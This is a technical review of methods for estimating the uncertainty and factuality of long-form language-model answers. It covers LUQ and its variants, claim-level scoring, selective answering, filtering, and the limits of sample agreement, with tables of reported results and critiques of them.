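Both variants take more computation than LUQ. The paper's appendix gives the number of NLI comparisons as $M \times M$ for LUQ and $N \times M^2$ for LUQ-Pair, for $N$ samples of $M$ sentences each. The first can't be right, because the number of comparisons must grow with the number of samples. By the definitions, LUQ compares each of the $M$ sentences in each of the $n+1$ answers with the $n$ other answers, which makes $n(n+1)M$ comparisons. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with all $M$ sentences in each of those other answers, which makes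 $n(n+1)M^2$. LUQ-Atomic makes $n(n+1)A$ comparisons, where $A$ is the number of claims per answer. Scoring only the original answer, as SelfCheckGPT does, removes the factor $n+1$, and Bouchard and colleagues give the same counts for that case.

The next table assumes five extra samples, ten sentences per answer and 45 atomic claims per answer.

| Method | Comparisons, original answer only | Comparisons, all six answers |
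|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 50 | 300 |
| LUQ-Pair | 500 | 3,000 |
| LUQ-Atomic | 225 | 1,350 |

The counts don't translate directly into time, because LUQ-Pair compares shorter texts and LUQ-Atomic also needs a language model to extract the claims. When Luo and colleagues timed the methods, writing the samples took most of the time for LUQ, and extracting the claims took most of it for LUQ-Atomic. For LUQ-Pair, the NLI comparisons were the slowest step.

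Zhang and colleagues recommend plain LUQ for general use. When accuracy matters more than time, they suggest LUQ-Atomic if the budget covers its calls to a language model, and LUQ-Pair otherwise.

### Results on biographies and diseases

The main test used biographies written by six models, with a prompt that asked for the person's birth, education, career, awards and influence. This detailed prompt probably helps LUQ because answers that cover the same topics are easier to compare. The researchers measured the original answer's factuality with FActScore and calculated its correlation with each uncertainty score. They left out questions that a model declined to answer.

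| Model | Average factuality | SelfCheckGPT | LUQ | LUQ-Pair | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | −0.53 | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.73 | −0.76 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 55.7% | −0.70 | −0.74 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47.2% | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.5% | −0.67 | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.76 |

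LUQ's correlation was strong, by the researchers' definition, for every model except GPT-4. For some models, it was much stronger than the correlation from whole-text comparison. For GPT-3.5, LUQ reached −0.71, while the degree score reached only −0.22. The researchers' lexical-similarity score came much closer, at −0.68 for the same model. They computed that score with BERTScore, which matches words by numerical representations of their meaning in context rather than counting shared words.

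The differences between LUQ and its variants are also small. The biography dataset lists 500 people, but a later experiment in the same paper apparently covered only 183, because every model's share of the answers is a multiple of 1/183. If the main test was the same size, a correlation of −0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.80 to −0.67. Comparisons between the scores are more precise than this interval suggests because they all used the same biographies, but an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02 is still weak evidence that one score is better.

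As the researchers point out, LUQ-Atomic may also lead because it and FActScore, the measure used to evaluate it, both use ChatGPT to split answers into claims. The other scores don't include this step.

To test LUQ outside biographies, the team wrote questions about 180 diseases, from diabetes and tuberculosis to rare conditions such as Epstein syndrome. They chose 36 diseases from each of five levels of prominence, measured by Wikipedia page views. Case numbers would have been misleading, because a rare disease like ALS gets a lot of attention and probably appears often in training data. LUQ's correlation was −0.67 for GPT-3.5 and −0.71 for Yi-34B-Chat, a little weaker than on biographies but stronger than the correlation for any other score.

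Three people also graded 50 of Yi-34B-Chat's biographies. LUQ's correlation with these grades was −0.69, and SelfCheckGPT's was −0.66. SelfCheckGPT's rank correlation was stronger than LUQ's by less than 0.01.

LUQ had its weakest result on GPT-4 because the model's high accuracy and its refusals (about 13% of the questions) left less variation to detect. This also affected the older scores. GPT-4 refused more often when the person was less prominent. It answered every question about people in the three most prominent groups, but declined about 25% of the questions about "rare" people and 30% about "very rare" ones. The refusals therefore removed many of the biographies that would have been mostly false, which would have been easiest for LUQ to identify.

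A narrower spread of uncertainty scores can weaken the correlation considerably even if the score works just as well. Suppose factuality falls in a straight line as uncertainty rises, with random scatter, and the correlation is −0.85. If the spread of the uncertainty scores halves and the scatter stays the same, the correlation weakens to −0.63, close to the figure for GPT-4. The researchers conclude that LUQ suits less factual models that don't express their own doubt, and argue that those models need an external score most.

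The strong correlations warrant some caution for the same reason. For most of the models, answers about prominent people were both more factual and less uncertain, so part of LUQ's success may come from separating famous people from obscure ones, which could also be done using Wikipedia page views.

The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, to 0.7. They also tried other values with three of the models. At low temperatures, the answers are too alike to reveal much, and the correlation weakens. Raising the temperature helps at first, but then the gains shrink and the correlation can weaken again. The researchers suspect this happens because very varied answers leave too many sentences without support from any other sample.

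More samples gave stronger correlations, but LUQ compares every answer with every other, so going from five extra samples to ten almost quadruples the number of comparisons. Bouchard and colleagues found very little improvement beyond five samples for scores similar to LUQ's, so five seems a sensible default.

### Newer models and other versions of LUQ

Later tests gave weaker results. Bouchard and colleagues collected biographies from five newer models and calculated the correlation between confidence and factuality, so a higher value is better here. All three rows use LUQ's ratio without the neutral class.

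| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ (sentences) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| LUQ-Pair | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| LUQ-Atomic | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Bouchard and colleagues scored only the original answer, as SelfCheckGPT does, and for the two sentence-based methods they graded whole sentences, rather than atomic claims, as right or wrong. Even so, a correlation of 0.33 is far too weak to rely on.

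LUQ-Pair did worse than LUQ on all five models, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it slightly better on all six of theirs. Keeping the highest support from unrelated sentences, as described above, could explain the poor result, but not the small gain in the earlier test. LUQ-Atomic kept its advantage, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash extracting the claims instead of ChatGPT. But Gemini extracted them for both the score and the grading, so the researchers' concern about fairness still applies.

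Luo and colleagues also report weak results for LUQ, but their figures are poor evidence about the method until someone explains a pattern in them. On biographies, LUQ's correlation was −0.55 for GPT-4.1 mini, −0.33 for Qwen2.5-32B and −0.32 for Llama 3 70B. On LongFact, a set of questions covering 38 topics, it was between −0.20 and −0.04. In all twelve rows of the paper's main results, the coefficients for eccentricity, degree, lexical similarity and LUQ are in the ratio 2:3:4:5, to within rounding. Correlations measured separately, on different models and questions, would almost never line up like this.

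Two teams that run "LUQ" on the same biographies could easily get different scores, because software libraries calculate it differently. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.luq*, from a widely used library of uncertainty scores, applies LUQ's ratio to whole answers without splitting them into sentences, which brings back the whole-text comparison that LUQ was designed to avoid. The guide to another library, CVS Health's *Long-Text Uncertainty Quantification (LUQ)*, splits the original answer into sentences or claims but doesn't score the other samples in the same way, and its example uses the full entailment probability.

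### Declining the most uncertain questions

A question-level score can be used for selective answering, in which the system declines to answer if the uncertainty is too high. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing up to 15% of the questions for each model, starting with the most uncertain. They chose 15% to match GPT-4, which declined a similar share on its own. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the average factuality of the removed answers.

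| Model | Factuality, all questions | After declining 15% | Declined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 75.0% | about 30% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 55.7% | 62.9% | about 15% |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47.2% | 53.3% | about 13% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | 49.5% | about 8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.5% | 47.5% | about 14% |

LUQ was good at finding the worst answers. On average, over 90% of the claims in Gemini 1.0 Pro's declined biographies were false. But a quarter of the claims in GPT-3.5's remaining biographies were also false, as were about half of those in Gemini 1.0 Pro's. Selective answering mainly removes biographies of people the model has almost no information about, and does little about a wrong date in an otherwise accurate biography.

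Since each model and task needs its own threshold, the researchers suggest a procedure for setting one:

1. Collect a set of questions that resemble those the system will get in real use.
2. Have the model answer them, and calculate the uncertainty for each.
3. Choose a threshold to suit the task, lower if errors are costly and higher if it is more important to answer.
4. Decide what the system should do above the threshold, such as declining, asking the user to clarify the question or using another method.

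Suppose someone has 200 test questions and wants to decline 15% of them. They sort the scores and put the threshold between the 170th lowest and the 171st. If those are 0.41 and 0.43, they can use 0.42. The score depends on the temperature and the model, so they have to repeat the procedure if they change either.

This is cheap because nobody has to check the answers, but it only controls how many questions the system declines. Someone has to grade at least a sample of the remaining answers to find out how accurate they are. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of FActScore at about $1 per 100 sentences, so grading all 200 answers, at ten sentences each, would have cost about $20.

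The test questions should also include the kinds of difficult questions that real users ask. LUQ's tests left out ambiguous questions, and the researchers warn that the link between uncertainty and factuality can fail if a model has learned more false information than true about a subject. Such a model may repeat the same error in every sample, giving an uncertainty score well below any threshold.

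### Choosing between several models' answers

In *LUQ-Ensemble*, several models answer the same question and the system returns the answer from the model with the lowest LUQ uncertainty. Voting, the usual way to combine short answers, doesn't work here because no two biographies are the same. The LUQ paper tests four combinations of models and counts a refusal as an answer with a factuality of zero and an uncertainty of one.

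| Models, with their own factuality | Factuality of the chosen answers | Gain over the best model | Answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-70B (47.2%), Gemini 1.0 Pro (42.7%), Vicuna-33B (42.5%) | 52.8% | 5.6 points | 42% |
| Yi-34B-Chat (55.7%), Tulu-2-70B (47.2%), Gemini 1.0 Pro (42.7%) | 58.8% | 3.1 points | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 (67.3%), Gemini 1.0 Pro (42.7%), Vicuna-33B (42.5%) | 67.4% | 0.1 points | 92% |
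| GPT-4 (72.1%), GPT-3.5 (67.3%), Yi-34B-Chat (55.7%) | 76.6% | 4.5 points | 60% |

The method helps when the models are of similar quality, because each is then more accurate than the others about some people. When one model is much better, the system chooses that model's answers almost every time and gains almost nothing. The third combination may gain nothing at all, because the paper elsewhere gives the factuality of GPT-3.5 alone as 68.3%, which is higher than the combined result.

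The gain over GPT-4 is harder to interpret because of how the test treats refusals. GPT-4 declined 10% to 13% of the questions, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The system replaces those refusals with another model's answer whenever another model gave one. If the replacements were 40% true, they would add four or five points, enough to account for the whole gain. This measure counts a biography that is 60% false as better than "I don't know", which many users would dispute.

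A poor uncertainty score can make the combination worse than its best member. With the first three models, choosing by eccentricity gave a factuality of 43.4%, below the 47.2% for Tulu-2-70B alone. Lexical similarity gave 47.6%, SelfCheckGPT 49.3% and LUQ 52.8%.

LUQ-Ensemble compares raw scores between models, although the researchers advise against using one threshold for all of them. Tulu-2-70B and Vicuna-33B had almost the same average uncertainty in the main test, 0.56 and 0.55, but Tulu-2-70B scored nearly five points higher on factuality. A model that gives more consistent answers than its knowledge justifies will be chosen too often. Anyone with a graded set of test questions could reduce this problem by working out what factuality each model's scores predict, then choosing the answer with the highest predicted factuality.

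## Scoring individual claims and removing the weak ones

LUQ-Atomic computes a support score for every claim in a biography but averages the scores into one number. Software that keeps the scores separate can mark Haagensen's birthplace as doubtful, or delete it, without changing the rest of the biography. Bouchard and colleagues describe such methods as combinations of three choices: how to split the answer into pieces, how to score each piece, and how to combine the scores.

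The researchers tested these choices on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, then answered every question ten more times. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the pieces of each original answer against Wikipedia, and left out claims that were matters of opinion.

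### Splitting the answer

Ordinary software can split a text into sentences almost instantly, while splitting it into atomic claims usually takes a language model. The biographies in this study had about five sentences and 22 to 24 claims each, so using claims also requires four or five times as many scores.

A language model could introduce errors when it rewrites sentences as claims, but such errors seem rare. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that misstated the original answer and 13 that were unclear without the surrounding text. They also found that three claims were missing.

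Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) object in *MUCH* that having a model write out every claim takes at least as much computation as writing the answer. The claims can also be hard to match to the original tokens, which is a problem for scores based on token probabilities. The researchers therefore wrote a splitter that follows fixed rules, so it always splits the same text in the same way. It starts a new piece at each punctuation mark or common word such as "was" or "in", unless the word before was also one of these. For example, it splits "Haagensen was born in Copenhagen in 1979" into "Haagensen", "was born", "in Copenhagen" and "in 1979". It took six seconds to split answers that had taken 2,758 seconds to write.

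It usefully separates the place from the date, but "in Copenhagen" isn't a complete statement. A program can still score the phrase by combining its token probabilities, but it can't sensibly check whether another biography entails the phrase. Methods that compare samples therefore still need self-contained claims.

### Four ways to score a claim

Take the claim "Haagensen was born in Copenhagen" from the Danish biography, and suppose the model has written five more biographies of him. The numbers in this example are invented.

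| Sample | Birthplace given | Probability that the sample entails the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rio de Janeiro | 0.01 |
| 2 | Copenhagen | 0.96 |
| 3 | Rio de Janeiro | 0.01 |
| 4 | None | 0.03 |
| 5 | None | 0.04 |

*Comparing the claim with whole samples* is the simplest method. An NLI model compares the claim with each biography, and the score is the average entailment probability, here 0.21. LUQ-Atomic does the same but leaves out the neutral class. Another version averages one minus the contradiction probability. That would give about 0.6, because samples 4 and 5, which don't contradict the claim, count as agreement.

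*Comparing the claim with its best match* requires splitting the samples into claims too. The NLI model compares "born in Copenhagen" with every claim in a sample, and the program keeps the highest probability. In sample 2 the match is exact, so the probability might rise from 0.96 to 0.99, but the average would still be about 0.22. LUQ-Pair does this with sentences, and it did worse than LUQ on these models' biographies. Bouchard and colleagues didn't try it with claims, because 25 claims and ten samples would need 6,250 comparisons for each question.

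*Re-asking* turns the claim into a question. To check a claim in a biography of Jonathan Haagensen, for example, a language model writes "Where was Jonathan Haagensen born?", and the original model answers several times without seeing the biography. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for paragraphs in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They had considered regenerating each sentence instead, but a specific question keeps the answers on one subject, while a regenerated sentence might be about Haagensen's family when the original was about his work.

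Their version collects three new answers, adds the original claim, and computes the semantic entropy of all four. Suppose the claim gives the city as Copenhagen. If the new answers are "Rio", "São Paulo" and "Copenhagen", the entropy is 1.5 bits. If all three are "Rio", it is only 0.81 bits, although this is stronger evidence against Copenhagen. The entropy is also 0.81 bits if two new answers are "Copenhagen" and one is "Rio". Entropy measures how much the four statements vary, but not whether the original claim is the one that differs from the rest.

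Bouchard and colleagues compare the first new answer with five others. Their formula doesn't include the original claim, so if the model now answers "Rio de Janeiro" all six times, the false claim that he was born in Copenhagen gets full confidence.

*Graph centrality* uses the connections among all the claims and answers. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, collect the distinct claims from several answers and draw a line between a claim and every answer that entails it. Counting a claim's lines gives its degree, which is the same as counting the answers that support it. They then ask whether a measure that takes in the rest of the graph would do better. The best one was closeness, which is higher the fewer steps it takes to get from a claim to everything else. For a graph with $m$ answers and $K$ distinct claims, the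 version used by Bouchard and colleagues is

$$C(s) = \frac{m + 2(K-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s, v)}$$

where $d(s,v)$ is the number of steps from claim $s$ to another claim or answer $v$. The numerator is the smallest possible total, which a claim reaches if every answer entails it. Here are four claims from the original biography and the five samples:

| Claim about Haagensen | Answers that entail it | Share of answers | Closeness |
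|---|---|---|---|
| He is an actor | All six | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| He began in the theatre | 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| He was born in Rio | 1, 3 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| He was born in Copenhagen | Original, 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The Copenhagen claim is one step from each of the two answers that support it and three steps from each of the other four. It is two steps from "actor" and four from each of the remaining claims. The total is 24 steps, and the smallest possible total is 12, so the closeness is 12/24, or 0.50. The two birthplaces have equal support, but Rio scores higher because the answers that mention it also mention the theatre, as does a third answer. Jiang and colleagues found that in biographies written by GPT-3.5, false claims tended to be further from other claims than true ones were.

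### Which scores find false claims

The table gives the AUROC for each approach on biographies. The graph, re-asking and sentence rows show the result of the best version for each model.

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Graph centrality | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
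| Elicited confidence | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Re-asking | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Best sentence-level score | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The best AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 across both datasets, and was lower on the science and geography questions (0.67 to 0.72) than on the biographies. No sentence-level score exceeded 0.72 on either dataset. Sentences are harder to score because many combine true and false claims. In the biographies, the graders marked 35% to 53% of sentences as correct, compared with 65% to 79% of claims.

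Plain entailment outperformed LUQ's ratio by up to 0.04 on individual claims, so the neutral class seems worth keeping when scoring them. Using three samples instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but using more than five usually added less than 0.01.

Graph centrality was never more than 0.01 ahead of the simple comparison, and choosing the best of five graph measures after seeing the results could explain that lead. Jiang and colleagues had found a larger advantage. With five answers, closeness centrality scored 0.89 for GPT-3.5, against 0.84 for counting supporting answers. The scores were 0.84 against 0.81 for GPT-4, and 0.86 against 0.80 for Llama 3 70B.

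Ties may explain part of the difference. A count out of five takes only a few values, so many claims get the same score, and closeness separates them. Adding elicited confidence to the count also breaks ties. When Jiang and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5, the AUROC rose to 0.87, a gain more than half as large as the one from closeness. Bouchard and colleagues averaged NLI probabilities, which rarely tie. But ties can't be the whole explanation, because Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) also counted supporting answers in *IUQ*, and in their tests closeness was 0.01 better on biographies and 0.01 worse on the LongFact questions.

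To elicit confidence, Bouchard and colleagues showed each model one claim at a time and had it choose from six phrases ranging from "no chance" to "almost certain". This method did much worse than comparing claims with samples for every model. It beat the best re-asking score for all five models on science and geography, but clearly beat it for only two on biographies.

These models are no longer new, and newer ones may state their confidence more accurately. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Asking the models afterwards how likely their answers were to be correct gave AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three more samples. But the models made only nine and eight errors, and the questions had short answers. The researchers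 also had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims with a confidence beside each one. Average confidence was 0.92 for the true claims and 0.83 for the false ones, but only five were false, too few to show whether newer models can judge claims in long answers.

### Why re-asking often fails

Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain the weakness of re-asking. The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model could give a different correct answer each time, so the true claim would get a low score. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer, so agreement would mean little.

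The original sentence, which lists all five professions, is easier to turn into a question, because "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. This fits the results, since re-asking usually did better with sentences than with claims, although sentences are harder to score by other methods. Farquhar and colleagues also used larger pieces. They extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies, about seven from each, which is roughly a third as many per biography as Bouchard and colleagues extracted. They found that re-asking had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

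The missing comparison with the original claim probably also contributes to the poor results. This matters most when the model wrote something false in a biography but can answer the direct question correctly, which is when re-asking should help.

### IUQ: checking the new answers against the biography

Fan and colleagues designed Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ) for biographies that are consistent but built on an early mistake. Llama 3.3 70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect, then credited him with an architecture firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All eleven claims in the biography were false. Three of the five sampled biographies described him as an architect, so that claim had a support of 0.60.

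IUQ combines this support with re-asking. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers each one three times without seeing the biography. It estimates what percentage of each answer contradicts the claim and the claims before it. The claim's faithfulness is one minus the average contradiction. When asked for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, so the claim's faithfulness was 0.17. The 0.5 is odd, since "architect" doesn't contradict "Irish architect". None of the new answers identified him as a car designer, but the disagreement was still a useful warning.

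A doubtful claim also lowers the confidence in the claims after it, by an amount that fades with distance:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \big(1 - F(c_j)\big)\, e^{-\lambda (i-j)}$$

Here $F(c_j)$ is the faithfulness of claim $j$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the claim about Byrne's profession, with an unfaithfulness of 0.83, adds 0.83 to its own penalty, 0.31 to the next claim's and 0.11 to the one after that. The paper then defines uncertainty as support multiplied by this penalty. That can't be the intended formula, because a claim would become more uncertain as more samples supported it. In the Byrne example, the researchers instead say that low faithfulness reduces the weight of the support, which makes sense.

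They tested IUQ on six models, with 50 people from the FActScore biographies and 50 LongFact topics. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Most of the improvement comes from the contradiction check, which raised the average on biographies by four of the models from 0.825 for support alone to 0.849. Passing the penalty on to later claims raised it to 0.856. Re-asking without the check, and scoring only the token probabilities of the new answers, gave a much lower average of 0.705 on biographies. This suggests that the new answers are most useful when they are compared with the original text.

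The researchers also tried checking the new answers against the claims that come later in the biography. This did worse on 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and they conclude that errors come from the model staying consistent with what it has already written. The test doesn't isolate that effect, because the normal version compares the answers with both the claim being scored and the earlier ones, while the reversed version leaves out the claim being scored. That omission could explain the lower scores.

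### What the methods cost

Suppose an answer has 25 claims in five sentences, and the model writes five more samples. Comparing each claim with each whole sample takes 25 × 5 = 125 NLI comparisons, five extra generations and one call to extract the claims. The table compares this with the alternatives, counting every call to a language model after the original answer.

| Method | NLI comparisons | Language-model calls |
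|---|---|---|
| Sentences against whole samples | 25 | 5 |
| Claims against whole samples | 125 | 6 |
| Claims against their best match | 3,125 | 11 |
| Graph centrality | 375 | 16 |
| Re-asking, one question per claim | 125 | 176 |
| Elicited confidence, one call per claim | 0 | 26 |

The graph method needs more comparisons because it checks every distinct claim from all the answers. Bouchard and colleagues used ten samples and found about three times as many distinct claims as there were in one answer. The table applies that ratio to five samples, so its figure of 375 is probably too high. The graph method also needs calls to split each sample into claims and merge the lists. Re-asking takes one call to write each question and six to answer it, although these answers are much shorter than biographies. Based on the running times Bouchard and colleagues report, 125 comparisons would take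 about ten seconds on an NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor.

By default, they recommend comparing claims with five whole samples using plain entailment. The results support this for the models they tested, since the graph scores require more computation and improve the AUROC by less than 0.01.

Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses 47% more tokens than the graph method. But their baseline includes almost 100,000 tokens per question for checking the claims against Wikipedia, which is part of the experiment, not the method. Without that step, the increase is about 81%.

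When token probabilities are available, methods that use them don't need extra samples. Dentan and colleagues built the MUCH dataset to test such methods. It contains 4,873 answers by four small open models in English, French, Spanish and German. The researchers' splitter divided these answers into 20,751 pieces. For every token, MUCH includes the model's scores for 24 possible choices, so other researchers can test a new method without generating the answers again.

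| Score | AUROC | Extra time, as a share of writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.732 | 0.5% |

SAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. Claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether a model's alternative tokens would change a claim's meaning, is the most accurate method but more than doubles the total time. It still detects only 48% of false claims when it wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Token entropy is nearly as accurate and adds almost no time, so it is a good option for checking answers as they appear.

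The answers in MUCH average only about 25 tokens, however, so the results may not carry over to biographies. When Fan and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability on biographies written by five open models, its average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the share of supporting samples. By contrast, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared claim scores for long answers and found that claim-conditioned probability was the best for every model. Someone with access to token probabilities should probably test both approaches before committing to extra samples.

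### Combining the scores, or removing claims

If a reader needs one number for the whole answer, the average claim score is a good choice. Bouchard and colleagues also tried the lowest claim score, which reduced the correlation with factuality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. A biography with one doubtful date can still be mostly true, but its lowest score reflects only that date. The lowest score makes more sense where a single false claim could do serious harm.

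The best method for scoring individual claims isn't always the best for scoring whole answers. On biographies, averaging plain entailment over the claims gave correlations with factuality of 0.56 to 0.73. On science and geography, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.50, and a version of re-asking did better for all five models. Re-asking may measure how well the model knows the subject, which would help to rank whole answers but not to find the false claim within an answer.

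Filtering uses the scores to change the answer. Jiang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Collect the claims and score each one.
2. Drop the claims whose confidence is below a threshold.
3. Have a language model write the remaining claims up as a new answer.

Bouchard and colleagues measured the effect of dropping different shares of the claims. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the least confident half raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90. Out of 100 claims, this would remove about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones, so just over half of the removed claims would be true.

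| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 72 | 28 |
| Kept | 45 | 5 |
| Deleted | 27 | 23 |

Jiang and colleagues recover some of the lost content by pooling claims from five answers before filtering, so a true detail that the original answer left out can appear in the final one. In a test on 180 biographies by GPT-3.5, their filtered answers were up to 18% more factual than ordinary answers with the same number of claims. Filtering only the original answer's claims could reach a higher peak accuracy but kept less content.

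Bouchard and colleagues report that a threshold chosen on the science and geography questions works almost as well on biographies. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of kept claims that are true with the share of true claims kept. For Llama 4 Maverick and plain entailment, F1 on biographies was 0.84 with a threshold chosen on biographies and 0.81 with the one chosen on the other questions. But 69% of that model's claims were true, so keeping every claim would also give an F1 of about 0.81. The threshold from the other questions may therefore have been no better than not filtering. Grading a sample of claims and counting the false ones that remain at each threshold is more informative.

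Conformal prediction uses graded examples more formally. It sets the threshold so that a chosen share of filtered answers, such as 80%, should meet a given standard of factuality. This holds on average over questions like the examples, but not necessarily for each kind of question. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction* therefore proposes a version that adapts to the prompt. The researchers tested it with Mistral 7B on questions about inventions and landmarks, two categories whose scores differ considerably.

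Filtering also hides the doubt from the reader. If it deletes Haagensen's birthplace, the new biography doesn't mention one, and readers can't tell whether it was left out because the model was uncertain or for lack of space. The remaining claims look more trustworthy because the obvious mistakes are gone, although one in ten may still be false. Bouchard and colleagues warn that people could rely too much on the answers as a result. Their software therefore returns the original answer and every claim's score along with the filtered version.

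Instead of deleting a claim with a low score, a system can look up evidence for it or pass the answer to a person, as *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes. For Haagensen, it could search for his birthplace and replace "Copenhagen" with "Rio de Janeiro", which is more useful to the reader than omitting the birthplace. The system would need to look up only the few claims with low scores, but it would not check a false claim with a high score.

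## When agreement among samples misleads

A false claim gets a high score when the model repeats it in nearly every sample. Sampling methods assume that a model will vary its answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that models can be wrong with high certainty. A model can also vary its answers when all of them are true.

Suppose two models answer "Where did Jonathan Haagensen grow up?" many times.

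| Model | Rio de Janeiro (true) | Copenhagen (false) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95% | 0.20 nats |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.67 nats |

(Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) By this score, model A looks much more reliable, although it is wrong 19 times out of 20.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, worked out when entropy can be trusted. For a question with one right answer, they measure a model's error as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to that answer. The error is 3.0 for model A and 0.51 for model B. High entropy always implies a substantial error, because if no answer has a probability above 60%, the right one doesn't either. Low entropy only shows that one answer dominates, and that answer may be false. The researchers proved a limit on how often this happens:

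$$\Pr\big(p \ge \gamma \mid H \le \delta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H \le \delta)}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the model's average error, $\delta$ is the entropy threshold, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the top answer can have at that threshold. When $\delta$ is 0.20, $\gamma$ is 0.95. If the average error is 0.3 and 80% of questions fall below the threshold, the right answer has a probability of at least 95% on about 87% of those questions. On the other 13%, the model could be as wrong as model A. Agreement is therefore good evidence when the model is usually right, but much weaker evidence on subjects where it is often wrong.

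### Errors that repeat

If a widely copied web page described Haagensen as Danish, a model trained on it might do the same in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues attribute some consistent errors to false training data, such as common misconceptions, and others to systematic failures of reasoning.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that three small open models answered correctly when asked directly, then looked for equivalent prompts that led to wrong answers. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty. That range covers only errors about facts the models knew, so it doesn't show how common confident errors are overall.

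In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied stable errors by comparing a model's most likely answer with 15 random samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. They then tested how well several scores separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. These are the average AUROCs for four models on two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science.

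| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, so semantic entropy had to be close to zero, and its result follows almost entirely from that definition. The other rows are more informative because their scores played no part in the selection. Those scores also got worse, which suggests that repeated errors resemble correct answers in other ways too.

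Tan and colleagues found that among models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many stable ones, or slightly more. Stable errors could therefore become a larger share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

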